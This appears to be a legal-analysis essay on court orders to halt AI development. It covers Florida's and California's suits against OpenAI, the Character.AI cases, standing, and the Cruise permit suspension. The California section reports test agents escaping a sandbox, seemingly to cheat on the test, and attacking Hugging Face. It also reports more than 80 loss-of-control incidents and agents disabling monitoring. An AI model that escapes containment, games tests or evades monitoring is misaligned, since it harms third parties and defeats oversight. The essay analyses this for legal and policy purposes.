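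The judge could make OpenAI's own conditions binding, so that the company could not drop them on its own. Someone would then have to decide whether the company had met them.

### Undefined guardrails

Florida's rules, like the federal ones, require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. The phrase "independent safety guardrails" doesn't meet this requirement. It is also unclear whether an update to ChatGPT counts as a new model, or whether a testing firm is independent if OpenAI pays it. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* calls them "third-party guardrails", which suggests that someone outside OpenAI would provide them but doesn't explain what they are.

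Suppose OpenAI hires outside testers, who spend a week with a partly trained model and report serious concerns. OpenAI reads the report and continues training. The company says the testing was the guardrail, and the state replies that a real guardrail would have stopped the training. A judge could not fairly hold OpenAI in contempt, because courts generally interpret an unclear order in favour of the party accused of disobeying it.

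A California court issued a much clearer order against OpenAI in April 2026, after a woman alleged that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fuelled his delusions. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026), she wanted OpenAI to cut off his access, stop him from opening new accounts and tell her if he tried to return. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep his account locked until a hearing on 6 May. She had sued the week before. It helped that OpenAI had already suspended the account and that anyone at the company could check whether it was still locked.

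Courts have been less receptive to broad requests. When Elon Musk tried to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company, a federal judge criticised his filings as vague and broad and indicated that she would probably refuse his request (Law360, *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit*, 2025).

Uthmeier could ask for a more precise order, such as one forbidding OpenAI to start any training run above 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 1047, until a named organisation had tested its latest model for listed abilities and reported to the court. The judge would then have to choose the tests and decide what result was good enough. The trade practices act allows the judge to appoint a special magistrate, who could take evidence from experts, but one trial court would still have to write a lot of regulation.

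A simpler order would require OpenAI to give the state 14 days' notice before it resumed training its most capable models. The judge could enforce this without defining a guardrail. The notice would not make a model safer by itself, but it would give the state time to raise a specific objection.

Some of the other requests are already precise. The complaint lists the steps OpenAI would have to take before collecting data from children under 13, including giving written notice and getting verifiable parental consent, and a judge could copy that list into an order almost word for word. The ban on prolonging conversations is harder to apply, because a follow-up question may both help the user and keep them talking. A ban on first-person language is easy to write, but OpenAI could object that it restricts speech, an argument the chatbot company Character.AI made when families sued it.

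### Florida's power over work in California

The OpenAI companies are registered in Delaware and headquartered in San Francisco, and Altman lives in California. Because the defendants are based elsewhere, a Florida court generally has personal jurisdiction (legal power over them) only for claims that arise from or relate to what they do in Florida. The state points to ChatGPT's millions of users there and the millions of dollars OpenAI earns from them each year.

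That is probably enough for the claims about ChatGPT. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the Supreme Court let people injured in car crashes sue Ford in their home states because it did a great deal of business there, even though it had designed, built and first sold the cars elsewhere. The argument is weaker for Altman, so the state alleges that he personally approved ChatGPT's features and directed its safety policies. It is also weaker for a model still in training, which has no users in Florida.

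A court with power over a company can order it to do things in other states, but the Constitution limits how far one state may govern what happens in another. The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs born to sows kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so producers complained that California was in effect regulating farms across the country. The Supreme Court rejected their challenge. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, found no general rule against state laws that have large effects elsewhere.

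*Ross* helps Florida, but the California law in that case covered only pork sold in California. A farmer could keep using small pens and sell the pork in other states. OpenAI could not avoid Florida's proposed order that way, because the order would forbid it to train a new model in California for customers in Texas even if it blocked every user in Florida.

The Supreme Court was less tolerant of this in *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), a punitive damages case. It held that a state may not punish a company in order to change conduct that is lawful in other states. Although an injunction is not a punishment, OpenAI could argue that the same principle protects it, because no other state's law appears to forbid training a model without independent guardrails.

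Uthmeier would have a much better chance if he asked the court to bar OpenAI from offering new models in Florida until they had passed independent tests. Such an order would resemble the pork law, and offering a product is clearly "trade or commerce". OpenAI could respond by withholding new models from Florida, which has about 7% of the US population, while continuing to train them in California. Floridians would be safer from a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, but not from an agent that breaks into a Florida hospital's network from a server in another state.

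## California's public nuisance suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over unreleased models. He accuses the company of testing AI agents so carelessly that they escaped and attacked other organisations' computers, and he wants a judge to order it to change how it develops and tests its models. He relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and the centuries-old doctrine of public nuisance. Public nuisance suits a danger inside a laboratory better than the consumer law in Florida's motion does, but Bonta will have to persuade a judge that it covers the risk of hacking.

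### The escape as evidence

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep them off the open internet. Agents running on the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the models were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026). The state says about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

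California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI puts safeguards in the models it releases, but Bonta alleges that it leaves them out or removes them during training and experiments. He also alleges that OpenAI knew the models without safeguards were dangerous and that, in the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

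Bonta's strongest evidence came from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. It would be hard for OpenAI to blame that many incidents on bad luck, but a judge could not tell from the number alone how serious they were. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Guardian that most of the incidents the company had found were of low severity and had little or no impact, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

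OpenAI's later publications also help the state. In early October, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta points to this report, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). It suggests that the danger did not end in July.

OpenAI's repairs are harder to use as evidence against it. In August, the company announced more isolated sandboxes and tighter limits on internet access. California's rules of evidence stop a plaintiff from using a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent, because companies might otherwise hesitate to fix anything. The rule probably doesn't protect an admission OpenAI made in the same announcement. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) quotes the company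 as saying that without sufficient safeguards its models can "find and exploit security weaknesses across multiple computer systems".

### The dispute over the subpoenas

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. At the end of that month, he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He says OpenAI responded to his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to people outside the company. OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive.

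Bonta could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoena. By suing instead, he gets the wider powers of a party to a lawsuit, including the power to question OpenAI's staff under oath, though the company can contest each demand and slow him down. His office will also need people who can understand the answers. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that he had announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

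The dispute shows a weakness in any stop order that depends on a lawsuit. Bonta has to learn about the danger from the company he wants to restrain. If OpenAI has told him too little, he cannot easily show a judge which tests are dangerous, and if he asks for an order covering all of them, OpenAI can object that he has no evidence about most of them.

### Two old laws instead of SB 53

Bonta brought the suit under the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which concerns public nuisance. SB 53, California's frontier-model law, appears in neither the caption nor Headwaters Wire's summary of the claims.

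SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, and breaking SB 53 might count as unlawful. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on dangerous capabilities. If that policy is also part of the framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish and follow, ignoring it would violate SB 53. An AI watchdog group made a similar accusation in February over a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

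SB 53 gives the state little help with the escapes themselves. It requires large developers to address the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight, but a loss of control is a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. Most of the 80 escapes would therefore probably fall outside the reporting duty unless a model had deceived OpenAI to avoid monitoring. SB 53 would also give Bonta a penalty, but he wants a court order. The statute is useful to him mainly because it turns a company's safety promises into duties he can enforce through an older law.

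Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta is seeking an injunction, the profits from the practices, and up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the judge counted each of 80 escapes as one violation, the penalties would total at most $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be far higher if the judge counted misleading statements separately. In 2022, a California appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, mostly under the same law, calculated by counting the company's misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants.

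Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits sued OpenAI and four other developers under the Unfair Competition Law. "Defendants must be stopped," they wrote in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Unlike the attorney general, a private plaintiff must show that it lost money or property because of the unfair practice, which may be difficult for an advocacy group.

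### The elements of a public nuisance

To prove a public nuisance in California, Bonta has to show four things.

1. The conduct causes a kind of harm that the law covers. Section 3479 of the Civil Code includes anything that injures health or obstructs the free use of property, so as to interfere with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property.
2. It affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time, though not necessarily equally. This comes from section 3480.
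3. The interference is substantial and unreasonable. Courts added this requirement, and they decide what is unreasonable by weighing the gravity of the harm against the usefulness of the conduct.
4. The defendant created the nuisance or helped to create it.

Section 3494 then lets an authorised public officer have the nuisance abated, meaning ended or removed. Unlike damages, abatement deals with future harm. A judge who finds that a factory is poisoning a river can order the owner to stop the discharge and clean up the riverbed, but the fishermen have to sue separately for the income they have already lost.

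The fourth element is the easiest for Bonta to prove. OpenAI built the agents, removed their safeguards and ran the tests. Nobody at the company told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but a defendant can be responsible for a nuisance without intending the harm. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI knew its models might do something like this.

The second element is much harder. An attack on Hugging Face primarily wrongs Hugging Face, which Nvidia has since bought and which can sue for its own losses. Bonta replies that people who rely on internet-connected computers should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves against OpenAI's experiments. This argument has some merit, since the agents could have attacked almost any target. But the same reasoning might make every company that sells insecure software a public nuisance, so a judge will want a narrower rule. The judge could limit liability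 to companies that knowingly run agents with hacking skills and no safeguards after earlier agents have escaped.

OpenAI's main public defence bears on whether its conduct was unreasonable. According to Boone, Pusateri objects that the suit seems to target OpenAI alone for a problem that "every major AI lab" has found. Anthropic, Meta and Google have said that their models staged similar attacks. But a common practice can still be a nuisance, and it is hard to call a danger unforeseeable when the whole industry knows about it. Pusateri's point is stronger as an objection to an order that binds OpenAI alone, as it is in Florida.

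Developers need to know what a model can do before they release it, so OpenAI could also argue that its tests are useful. Bonta can accept that OpenAI should test its models and object only to testing them in a weak sandbox without proper monitoring. The benefit to weigh against the danger is then the time and money that OpenAI saved.

### Lead paint and opioids

Bonta's best precedent is *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co.* (2017). Ten California cities and counties sued paint manufacturers over lead paint, which can damage children's brains. A trial judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for inspecting homes and making them safe. The appeals court upheld their liability for homes built before 1951, because the companies had promoted lead paint for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. The court rejected the argument that paint inside private houses could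 not interfere with a public right.

*ConAgra* helps Bonta because it lets a judge treat many private dangers as one public problem and allows money for preventing harm in homes where lead has not yet poisoned anyone. But the facts in *ConAgra* were stronger. Lead paint was on the walls of a huge number of homes and doctors understood what it did to children, whereas OpenAI's agents are known to have attacked a much smaller number of organisations.

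The case also took 19 years. Santa Clara County sued in 2000, the trial judge ruled in 2014, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. At that pace, a frontier model might be obsolete before the first hearing.

The Oklahoma Supreme Court took a much narrower view in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021). The state had won $465 million at trial by arguing that the company's marketing of opioid painkillers had created a public nuisance. The justices reversed the award, reasoning that manufacturing and selling a product rarely violates a public right, that a manufacturer does not control a product after selling it, and that the state's theory could make manufacturers liable indefinitely.

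California judges do not have to follow Oklahoma's decision, and two of its three reasons hardly apply to OpenAI. The company had not sold the experimental models but was running them itself and could have shut them down. A judge can therefore order it to stop a test, whereas no judge could have recalled pills that patients had already taken. Liability would also end when OpenAI changed its practices, rather than continuing indefinitely. OpenAI will surely raise the remaining objection, which concerns public rights.

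### Whether a future risk is enough

Bonta warns that escaped agents could interfere with "power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospital systems, and financial institutions" (NPR, quoted in Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). None of the harm he alleges so far is on that scale. California judges can forbid a threatened nuisance before it happens, but they generally require more than a possibility or fear of injury.

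Suppose OpenAI's agents escaped 80 times in the next year, and each escape had a one-in-a-thousand chance of shutting down a hospital or part of the power grid. The chance of at least one such disaster would be 1 − 0.999^80, or about 8%, so Bonta would lose if he had to show that a disaster was likely.

He would do better to argue that the escapes are the nuisance. They have already happened many times, and more are almost certain without better safeguards. The 8% chance of a disaster then becomes part of the gravity of the harm, which the judge weighs against the benefit of testing in this way. The federal test in *Winter* requires the irreparable harm itself to be likely, so nuisance law may be better suited to rare, catastrophic risks.

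OpenAI can argue that it has already dealt with the hazard through its new sandboxes and monitoring. A judge would need evidence that these repairs work, and OpenAI's own October report about agents disabling monitoring gives reason to doubt it. According to the state, OpenAI also announced a voluntary pause in training its most capable models on 25 September, but ended it on 1 October.

### Getting an order before trial

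Bonta does not appear to have asked for a preliminary injunction when he sued. If he asks for one and shows that he will probably win the case, he can rely on California's presumption that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The presumption comes from *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), in which a county accused a waste company of accepting kinds of waste that its land-use permit did not cover. A defendant can rebut it by showing that the injunction would cause it grave or irreparable harm. If it does, the judge weighs the actual harm to each side and the strength of the government's case.

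The presumption is based on lawmakers' earlier decision that the forbidden activity is harmful. OpenAI could object that lawmakers made no such decision about its tests, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unfair business in general. California relied on a more specific law in 2020, when it sued Uber and Lyft for treating drivers as independent contractors. The legislature had recently tightened the rules on who counts as an employee and authorised injunctions to enforce them. The state got a preliminary injunction about three months after suing, but an appeals court put it on hold during the appeal, and voters exempted the companies before the injunction took effect.

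How easily OpenAI could rebut the presumption depends on what Bonta asks for. An order to stop all training might cost OpenAI billions of dollars and make it lose its place in the market. California would not have to post security, so OpenAI might never recover those losses if the judge turned out to be wrong. Such losses would probably count as grave harm. An order to disconnect certain test machines from the internet would be an inconvenience, and OpenAI would struggle to show any greater harm.

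The wording also affects how soon the order takes effect. In California, an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that requires a defendant to do something new, but usually not one that only forbids it to act. OpenAI could therefore delay an order to build a better monitoring system by appealing, but it would normally have to obey a ban on running agents on internet-connected machines without safeguards during the appeal.

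There were no reports of a ruling or a court response from OpenAI by 17 November. Five days later, Bonta explained the case in his weekly newsletter, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The lawsuit came nearly four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and for at least part of that time the company was training its most capable models with no court order restraining it.

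### Testing as the source of the danger

A power to stop deployment would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not deployed the models and the agents needed only a computer with a way onto the internet. SB 1047's release ban would not have prevented it either, though the bill's separate duties before training might have helped.

Release is usually the most important point for a model that helps people make weapons, because few people can use it before then. An agent that can act on its own may be most dangerous earlier, while researchers are testing it without safeguards and do not yet know what it can do. An official who cannot act until such an agent is released may be months too late.

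But evaluators often remove a model's safeguards on purpose, to measure what it can do rather than how often it refuses. If a judge banned such tests, OpenAI might release a dangerous model without knowing it was dangerous. A good order would therefore regulate how tests are run. It could forbid OpenAI from running a model without safeguards on any machine that can reach the internet, require someone to watch the agents while they run, and make the company report each escape to the attorney general within 24 hours. Unlike Florida's "independent safety guardrails", all three are requirements an inspector could check.

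A California court could also issue such an order without Florida's problem of controlling work in another state.

Bonta already had some influence over OpenAI's internal safety. When he cleared its restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement requiring an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which draws on Politico's reporting. The committee evidently did not prevent the July attack.

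On the day Bonta sued, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026). The evaluators could notice an escape sooner than Hugging Face did, but OpenAI's promise to let them watch doesn't give them the power to stop a test. The two sides could settle the case with a court order that gives the evaluators the right to halt a test when an agent escapes. OpenAI would then be in contempt if it overruled them.

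## Character.AI and withdrawal under the pressure of lawsuits

Character.AI is an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters such as video-game heroes and celebrities. On 29 October 2025, its maker, Character Technologies, announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with the characters. No court or agency had ordered the company to act, but several families had sued it over harm to their children. Florida wants a judge to impose a similar ban on ChatGPT.

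### From the first lawsuit to the ban

Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, began using Character.AI shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. He died by suicide in February 2024, minutes after exchanging messages with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in federal court that October. The same day, Character Technologies introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*.

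Two Texas families also sued, over children aged 11 and 17. They alleged that a chatbot told one child to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*).

In the main ruling in Garcia's case, on 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of it. Five months later, Character.AI announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chat. It first limited them to two hours of chat a day, then reduced the limit over the following weeks. The ban took effect on 25 November, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters.

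In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit and several others on confidential terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

### How much the lawsuits mattered

In its announcement, which Gavin Boyle quotes in Movieguide, the company gave other reasons for the ban: "recent news reports raising questions" and questions from regulators. It might have avoided naming the lawsuits as a reason because the families' lawyers could have quoted such a statement against it.

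The timing suggests that regulators and lawmakers mattered a great deal. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, began asking Character.AI and six other companies how their chatbots affected children. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October. On 28 October, the day before the company's announcement, two US senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the decision to lawmakers and the lawsuits.

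The lawsuits had also helped create the political pressure. Garcia (2025) testified to a Senate committee in September, describing a chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids", and gave the senators filings from her case. Most plausibly, the families' lawsuits made teenage users a serious legal risk, and the prospect of legislation then determined when the company acted. The smaller changes it made on the day Garcia sued are easier to attribute to a lawsuit alone.

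The ban was also easier for Character.AI because the company could remove much of its legal risk and keep most of its audience. *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* (Edwards, 2025) reports that fewer than 10% of users said they were under 18, although some children presumably lied about their age. A frontier developer whose main product turned out to be dangerous would find it much harder to withdraw that product.

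Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step". She objected that the company had kept the design features that make users, including adults, emotionally dependent. She also said it had not addressed the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off children who already depended on the chatbots. A judge writing a stop order for a companion chatbot would face the same problem, and might reasonably phase the order in over a few weeks.

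### Kentucky's request for a permanent order

Character Technologies could reverse its ban at any time. On 8 January 2026, about six weeks after the ban took effect, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued the company. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes this as the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot. A month earlier, 42 attorneys general had written to more than a dozen technology companies asking for stronger safeguards.

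Coleman wants civil penalties, the company's profits and a permanent injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. A judge grants a permanent injunction only after the plaintiff has won, so it is no use in an emergency. But an injunction that covered open-ended chat for minors would put the company in contempt of court if it brought the feature back.

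Coleman requested a very broad order. According to Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026), he asked the court to forbid "future false, misleading, deceptive, and/or unfair acts or practices" in how the company designs, promotes and distributes the app. Such an order would do little more than tell the company to obey consumer law, which it already has to do. The company's own announcement would be a better model because it specified a function, an age limit and a date.

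### What *Garcia* decided about speech and products

The defendants had asked Conway to dismiss the case before hearing any evidence. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether the law could support the claims. Conway therefore decided less than some commentary on *Garcia v. Character Technologies* suggests.

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit because users had a right to receive what the chatbots wrote. Conway agreed that the company could raise its users' rights. She compared it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to argue on behalf of young men Oklahoma had forbidden to buy beer.

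But the company still had to show that chatbot output is speech. It compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway replied that games have this protection because they communicate ideas, and that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model also communicate ideas. She cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision about content to an AI.

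Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman highlights those last three words, which left her free to change her mind later.

The company also argued that Character.AI was a service, which mattered because Florida's strict liability covers only products. Strict liability makes a manufacturer pay for a defect even if it was careful. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Conway treated the app as a product if a claim concerned defects in the app itself "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". A missing age check is clearly a defect in the app, and a sad story a character tells is clearly expression. A chatbot's insistence that it is a real person is harder to classify, because it consists of words but may result from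 how the company designed the app.

She also let Garcia pursue claims against Google, which had allegedly supplied technology and computing power for the app while knowing of the dangers, and this gave the families a much richer defendant.

Free-speech groups wanted a higher court to review the decision quickly. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that Conway had presumed the output was not expressive and had overlooked some of the people whose rights were at stake. Two digital-rights groups also supported an immediate appeal in CDT and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). But a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, and the case settled before an appeals court had answered the question. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

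### Stop orders and prior restraint

According to AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct*, Garcia sought both damages and an order that would have fundamentally changed how the chatbots worked, and the company argued that such an order would violate its users' right to receive speech. A developer could raise the same objection to almost any order to stop a deployment.

The objection is that the order would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, even on speech they could punish afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), officials had used a public nuisance law to obtain an injunction shutting down a newspaper that published scandalous attacks on them, and the Supreme Court struck down the injunction. If chatbot output is speech, an order withdrawing a popular model would prevent millions of conversations a day, nearly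 all of them harmless.

The usual reply is that the order regulates conduct or product safety. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookshop because prostitution took place there. The First Amendment did not prevent the closure because it had nothing to do with the books. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok, which about 170 million Americans used, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices accepted that Congress wanted to protect users' data, not suppress their speech.

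This reply works very well for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because an agent that breaks into a company's network is not expressing an idea to anyone. An order to keep it off the internet would restrict very little speech.

It works less well when the danger comes from what a model tells people. Instructions for making a pathogen are words, and they are dangerous because a reader can understand them. The closest precedent is probably *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. He thought the risk of nuclear war outweighed the harm to free speech. The government dropped the case about six months later, after others had published similar information. Another judge might well restrain a model that gives detailed help with weapons, but the order would be pointless once copies of the model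 were freely available.

A plaintiff also has to choose between two kinds of order, and the developer can challenge either. An order forbidding answers about pathogens restricts little speech, but courts are particularly suspicious of orders that single out a subject. Ordering the developer to withdraw the whole model does not single out a subject, but it restricts far more speech. The narrower order seems easier to defend if the plaintiff can show that the answers would help someone kill people, because the government would then have an extremely strong reason to forbid those answers.

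The April 2026 order that kept an alleged stalker locked out of ChatGPT is the closest thing to a free-speech test since *Garcia*, because it cut him off from everything the chatbot might have told him. But OpenAI had already suspended his account, so it had little reason to fight the order on those grounds.

### Private plaintiffs and standing

The woman who won that order got it four days after suing. She sued on 9 April, and the next day, in *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026), she asked for a restraining order and faster access to evidence. The judge granted the restraining order on 13 April. The plaintiff could describe a specific danger to herself from a named man with a particular account.

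People who fear what AI might do to everyone find it much harder to sue, because a plaintiff needs standing, which is a sufficient personal stake in the dispute. In federal court, the plaintiff must show that their injury is real and either present or imminent, that the defendant caused it, and that a court order would probably remedy it.

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate in Hawaii, sued OpenAI in May 2025 and asked for a restraining order to keep its products out of the state. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt explained that the requested pause would last until OpenAI adopted safety measures it had itself endorsed, such as devoting 20% of its computing resources to safety research.

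Judge Jill Otake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the suit that September (*Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc*, 2025). Hunt had alleged that AI "could" disrupt jobs and "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture, and Otake found these harms too speculative. She also found that they threatened Hunt no more than anyone else in Hawaii, and that Hunt's expertise in AI safety did not change that. An order against OpenAI also might not have helped, because other companies could have kept offering similar systems.

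Otake allowed Hunt to try again. Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025) reports that Hunt amended the complaint and renewed the request, and that on 9 October the judge told OpenAI to respond. Federal judges in California dismissed two other private suits against OpenAI. One was over AI's risks to humanity, and the judge in that case reminded the plaintiffs that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

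Hunt might have done better in a state court, where the federal rules on standing do not apply. The four nonprofits that sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business on 12 November 2026 chose a state court in San Francisco. The Unfair Competition Law still requires them to show a loss of money or property, but Justice Evans (2023) wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Cal. Medical Assn. v. Aetna Health of Cal., Inc.* that staff time can count. A doctors' association had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to an insurer's policy, and the court held that this could be enough if the work served the association's existing mission and was not preparation for the lawsuit.

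The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Public Citizen, a consumer group that works on many issues, can probably show this more easily than the Alliance for Secure AI, which would have been working on AI anyway. The Unfair Competition Law also doesn't separately require plaintiffs to show that the order would remedy their injury, a requirement that was one of Hunt's problems.

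The nonprofits want a much more ambitious order than Hunt's pause. They ask the judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the day of the lawsuit, according to Hetzscholdt's *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026). They also want to stop AI systems from running research into more capable AI. An order against five companies would partly answer the complaint that a suit singles out one developer. But the judge would have to decide whether a model that is better at programming and worse at biology is "more capable". No court had ruled by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

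Even if the nonprofits have standing, they lack several advantages that California's attorney general has under the same law.

| | Attorney general | Private plaintiff |
|---|---|---|
| Personal loss | Not needed | Must have lost money or property |
| Evidence before suing | Can issue investigative subpoenas | Mostly public information and insiders |
| Harm to the public before trial | Judge may presume that it outweighs the developer's | Must prove it |
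| Security against a wrongful order | Not needed | Usually required |
| Civil penalties | Yes | No |

The security that a court may require plaintiffs to post could be the biggest obstacle. If five leading developers could not release new models for a year, they might lose many billions of dollars, a sum no advocacy group could guarantee. Private plaintiffs can therefore achieve much of what an attorney general can when the order is narrow and costs little to obey, but probably not when they want to halt a frontier model.

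### What liability cannot prevent

The Character.AI cases were fairly well suited to liability claims. The families could identify the victims, they had evidence of the conversations, and the companies could afford to settle. Even so, Character.AI did not end open-ended chat for minors until 13 months after Garcia sued and 21 months after her son died.

Damages would be a much weaker deterrent against a catastrophe. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion is considering a release that has a 1% chance of killing a million people. At $13 million per death, roughly the value US regulators put on a life saved, the damage would be $13 trillion, so the expected harm is $130 billion. The developer can lose at most its $500 billion, so its expected payment is no more than $5 billion. If it expects to earn $20 billion from the release, going ahead is profitable for its shareholders even though the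 expected harm to other people is more than six times those earnings.

Proof would be difficult too. Garcia could point to messages on her son's account, but investigators might never learn whether the person who started a pandemic had used a particular model. The developer would therefore expect to pay even less.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, and that developers be required to carry liability insurance. The extra damages would make a developer pay for reckless risks while it still had the money. But courts could award them only after an accident, and a catastrophe might happen without a smaller accident first. Compulsory insurance could take effect sooner, because a developer could not legally release a model that no insurer would cover. Insurers would in effect decide which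 models were safe enough to deploy.

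## The suspension of Cruise's driverless permits

California requires driverless-car companies to carry insurance or otherwise show that they can pay for accidents. They also need a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which can take it away. On 24 October 2023, the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, with immediate effect. The DMV did not have to ask a judge or hold a hearing first.

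### The collision and the briefings

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, causing severe injuries.

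Cruise briefed several agencies the next day. More than 100 of its employees already knew about the dragging, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with the state. Cruise's representatives planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". None of them mentioned the dragging to the DMV, and a bad internet connection may have kept officials from seeing it in the video. The DMV maintains that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. That afternoon, San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials watched the full video without interruptions, noticed that the car had moved again and asked about it.

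The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency. It asked Cruise for the full video on 10 October and received it three days later.

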